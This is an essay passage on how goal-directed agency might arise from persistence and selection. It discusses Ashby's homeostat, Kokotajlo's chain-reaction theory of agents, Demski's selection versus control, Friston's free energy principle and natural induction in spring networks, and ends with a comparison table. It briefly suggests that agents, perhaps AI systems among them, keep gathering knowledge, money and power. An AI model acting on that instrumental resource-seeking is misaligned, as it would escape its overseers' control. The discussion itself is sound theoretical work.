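A single system can also keep part of what works. In the late 1940s the cyberneticist Ross Ashby built the "homeostat", a machine with four linked units. Whenever a disturbance pushed one of its variables out of a set range, the machine rewired itself at random until it found a stable arrangement. Lenton and others call this process "sequential selection", because the arrangements occur one after another instead of side by side.

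How well such a search works depends on how much each failure destroys. Suppose again that each of 30 parts has a 1/10 chance of being right on a random try. Finding the full set takes 10³⁰ tries on average if every failure resets the whole system, but only about 38 if the right parts stay in place while the others change. Lenton likewise argues that a system becomes more stable over time only if it has some "memory" of its past states.

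Part of the trend towards stability needs no selection. A gas molecule wandering at random through three connected boxes with volumes of 1, 10 and 100 will spend 90% of its time in the largest, because that box contains most of the space. Lenton calls this an entropic ratchet, and thinks biospheres drift towards large, diverse states for the same reason. In a simulation called Tangled Nature, mutant species sometimes disrupt a community, which then reorganises. Populous, diverse communities are harder to disrupt, so upheavals tend to become rarer over time.

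The homeostat behaves as if it had the goal of keeping its variables in range, but Ashby chose the range and built the mechanism that rewired the machine when its variables left it. A biosphere has no such mechanism, and only a collapse would rearrange it. If life happened to stabilise a planet's temperature, the planet might still have the plasticity and persistence that Nagel required of goal-directed processes. Hermida and Okasha point out that with only one biosphere, we can't tell whether it lasted because of its stabilising traits or by luck. They compare this to a single toss of a biased coin, which can't show whether the bias or chance made it land heads.

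### Agents as chain reactions

In *Why agents are powerful*, Kokotajlo (2022) proposes a theory of agents that starts from self-reinforcing loops rather than reproduction. A fire uses heat to release more heat from its fuel, and spreads wherever there is more to burn. Similarly, an agent uses knowledge, money and power to get more of all three. These resources are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Kokotajlo thinks learning or imitating others can also sustain such a loop, but the largest loops tend to have a planner at the centre.

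Unlike heredity, the theory explains how agents could come to control a large share of the world's resources even if their number stayed the same. A firm can grow from ten employees to ten thousand without leaving copies of itself, and a person can learn from one job how to get a better one. The theory also gives a reason to expect agents to have general abilities. Kokotajlo argues that the best way to reach a difficult goal is often to gather resources first and pursue the goal later.

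A fire grows by its own output but has no goal, so this kind of growth isn't enough for agency. The theory has to show that planners grow faster. Suppose a simple forager turns each unit of resources into 1.10 units per round, while a planner gets 1.15 units for each unit it invests but uses 3% of its resources on planning. The planner grows by a factor of about 1.116 per round and has about four times as much as the simple forager after 100 rounds. If planning used 5%, the factor would be about 1.093 and the simple forager would grow faster. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the advantage of agents is an empirical claim about our world, and calls the theory "a beta version at best", without a proof or a decisive study behind it.

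The comparison with fire also covers bacteria, which turn sugar into more bacteria. Their chain reaction is reproduction, and it explains nothing that heredity doesn't. Most animals also can't keep accumulating resources for long. A mouse that finds plenty of food stops growing at its adult size and turns the surplus into fat or offspring. The theory adds most when individuals can keep reinvesting what they gain, as people, firms and perhaps AI systems can.

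### Selection and control

A selection process can behave differently from the things it produces. The AI researcher Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimisation" for two different activities. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each, and keep the best. A controller gets only one path through the world, and every choice it makes affects what it can do next. *Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with two ways of finding a target. A heat-seeking missile steers towards warmth and can't start again, while someone who could teleport anywhere and back could check one place after another.

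On this distinction, a persistence filter is the simplest selection process, with a single round. Natural selection is far more powerful because it runs many rounds. A thermostat, by contrast, is a controller that compares no alternatives. Most of the behaviour that makes animals look like agents is control, so the question here is when selection produces controllers.

Suppose someone tests many heaters and keeps those that bring a room closest to the right temperature within ten minutes. If a draught always cools the room by 3 degrees, a heater that always adds 3 degrees can't be beaten. But if the draught cools some rooms by 1 degree and others by 5, that heater is off by 2 degrees in both kinds of room. A heater that halves the remaining error every minute brings even a 5-degree error below a hundredth of a degree in ten minutes. The tester has only selected among finished heaters, yet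 the winner can control the temperature in rooms that weren't in the test. Selection favoured control only because the draught varied between rooms and the heater could sense the error.

Selection can also occur inside a controller. A chess program gets only one attempt at each game, but it chooses its moves by examining many possible continuations. Hubinger and colleagues counted only systems with this kind of internal search as optimisers, which excludes plants and most thermostats. Demski thinks this definition leaves out too much, because a plant reaches complicated ends in a complicated environment without any apparent search.

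The distinction between selection and control is not sharp. An animal choosing between food sources is testing options, but it also has to live on what each choice gives it, so Demski counts this as control. Natural selection differs from an ordinary search in a similar way, because under frequency dependence an option's score depends on what was tried before. For example, the spread of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma lowers everyone's payoff. Demski admits to being somewhat confused, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system.

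### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a much shorter route from persistence to something like agency. According to his free energy principle, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings will look as if it were predicting what it senses and acting to make its predictions come true. The quantity it appears to minimise is

$$F=-\ln p(s)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid s)\big]$$

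Here s is what the system senses, x is the hidden state of the world outside, p is the system's model of both, and q is the belief about x that its internal states encode. The first term, "surprise", is large when s is improbable under p. The second term measures how far q is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give, and is never negative.

Suppose a lizard's model gives warm skin a probability of 0.9 and cold skin 0.1. The surprise is about 0.1 when its skin is warm and 2.3 when it is cold. A cold lizard can lower its free energy by crawling into the sun, which reduces the first term, or by correcting its beliefs about where it is, which reduces the second.

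Friston applies this to things in general using a "Markov blanket", a set of boundary states through which the inside and outside of a system influence each other. A system that lasts spends most of its time in a limited range of states. If the model gives these states a high probability, staying in them amounts to avoiding surprise.

Critics have disputed several steps. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that a Markov blanket is a statistical feature of a model, and that treating it as a physical boundary requires further assumptions. The same year, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested the mathematics on simple linear systems and found that the required conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, which excluded typical couplings between perception and action. Supporters have also had to distinguish living things from other systems that meet the basic conditions. Michael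 Kirchhoff, Friston and others accepted in 2018 that coupled pendulums meet them, but attributed a stronger kind of inference only to systems that can anticipate the effects of their actions.

The most relevant objection to the free energy principle is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues replied that a dark room would surprise most animals, because their models predict that they will eat and explore. This reply is reasonable, but it means the goals are already in the model. For animals, the obvious source of these predictions is natural selection, together with learning. One could also say that a rock "predicts" it will lie still, but this description is no shorter than one that leaves prediction out. The free energy principle may be a useful way to describe goal-seeking systems, but it doesn't explain why they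 are more common than one would otherwise expect.

### Adaptation in a network of springs

Christopher Buckley, Beren Millidge and Alexander Tschantz worked with Aguilera on that critique, and they are also among the researchers who have proposed a different source of adaptation. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, simulated masses connected by springs that slowly give way. If something holds a real spring stretched for long enough, its natural length increases a little. In the simulation, the natural length changes at the rate

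$$\dot l_{ij}=\frac{k}{\gamma_m}\,(r_{ij}-l_{ij})$$

where r_ij is the distance between masses i and j, l_ij is the natural length of the spring between them, k is its stiffness and γ_m is its resistance to permanent change. The process has four steps:

1. The masses move until the forces on them balance. Some springs usually remain stretched or squashed, so the network is under stress.
2. While the masses rest there, the springs slowly adjust, which reduces the stress in that arrangement and makes the network more likely to return to it.
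3. A shock scatters the masses, and they settle again, often into a different arrangement.
4. After many shocks, the springs have adjusted to a whole range of arrangements, and to the patterns these have in common.

Buckley and colleagues let the springs in a network of 15 masses adjust to one arbitrarily chosen arrangement. The masses then returned to it from more than 98% of random starting positions. With repeated shocks, a network of 300 masses settled into arrangements with less stress, measured with the original springs, than any it had reached before the springs changed. In the median of ten runs, the final arrangement was 3.4 standard deviations better than the average one from before the change.

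Two effects explain this. Arrangements with little stress tend to attract the masses from more starting positions, so the network settles into them more often and the springs adjust to them more. The springs also link many masses at once, so patterns from several fairly good arrangements can combine into a better one that the network has never reached. Because nothing in the simulation reproduces or dies, Buckley and colleagues conclude that natural selection isn't the only possible source of spontaneous adaptation. In *Evolution by natural induction*, Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) extend the argument to evolutionary biology, where they challenge the assumption that only natural selection can produce adaptation.

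The result depends on what "adaptation" means. Buckley and colleagues define it as getting better at solving a problem with experience, and the springs meet that standard, but the improvement is moderate. If the original network's results follow a normal distribution even far from the average, about one try in 3,000 would match the median run by luck, so a persistence filter acting on a few thousand unmodified networks could do as well. In a harder test with two-valued variables, eight of ten runs were more than 4 standard deviations better than average, which under the same assumption would happen by luck in about one try in 32,000.

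The network only reduces the stress in its own springs, or in other springs connected to them. Reducing that stress may or may not help an organism survive, and nothing in the process favours the cases where it does. A trained network does reach the same few arrangements from many starting positions, but a marble in a bowl also settles in the same place wherever it starts, and the changes in the springs have in effect reshaped the bowl. Natural induction could still improve the variation available to natural selection, since a lineage could keep the networks whose low-stress arrangements happened to be useful.

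The table compares these processes with the kinds of selection among firms, traders and AI systems.

| Kind of selection | What it needs | What it favours | Does goal-seeking follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence filter | A varied population | Durability | No, it can only keep agents that already exist |
| Sequential selection in one system | Repeated upheavals, and memory if stability is to grow | Arrangements that are hard to disrupt | Sometimes regulation, but not planning |
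| Cumulative natural selection | Copying, heredity and new variation over many rounds | Traits that leave more copies in current conditions | Often, where conditions vary, cues are reliable and control is worth its cost |
| Competition among firms or traders | Reinvestment and stable habits | Growth and survival of capital | Not necessarily, since a fixed rule can win while conditions stay the same |
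| Machine training | A score set by people and many small adjustments | Whatever raises the score | Planning sometimes does, but evidence of lasting goals is weaker |
| Breeding by people | Human control over which versions reproduce | Traits that people want, or that pass their tests | Only if people want it or it helps to pass the tests |
| Chain reactions in resources | Gains that can produce further gains | Fast growth | Only where planning returns more than it uses up |
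| Natural induction | Connections that give way slowly, and repeated shocks | Arrangements with little internal stress | Only in the weak sense of returning to the same few states |
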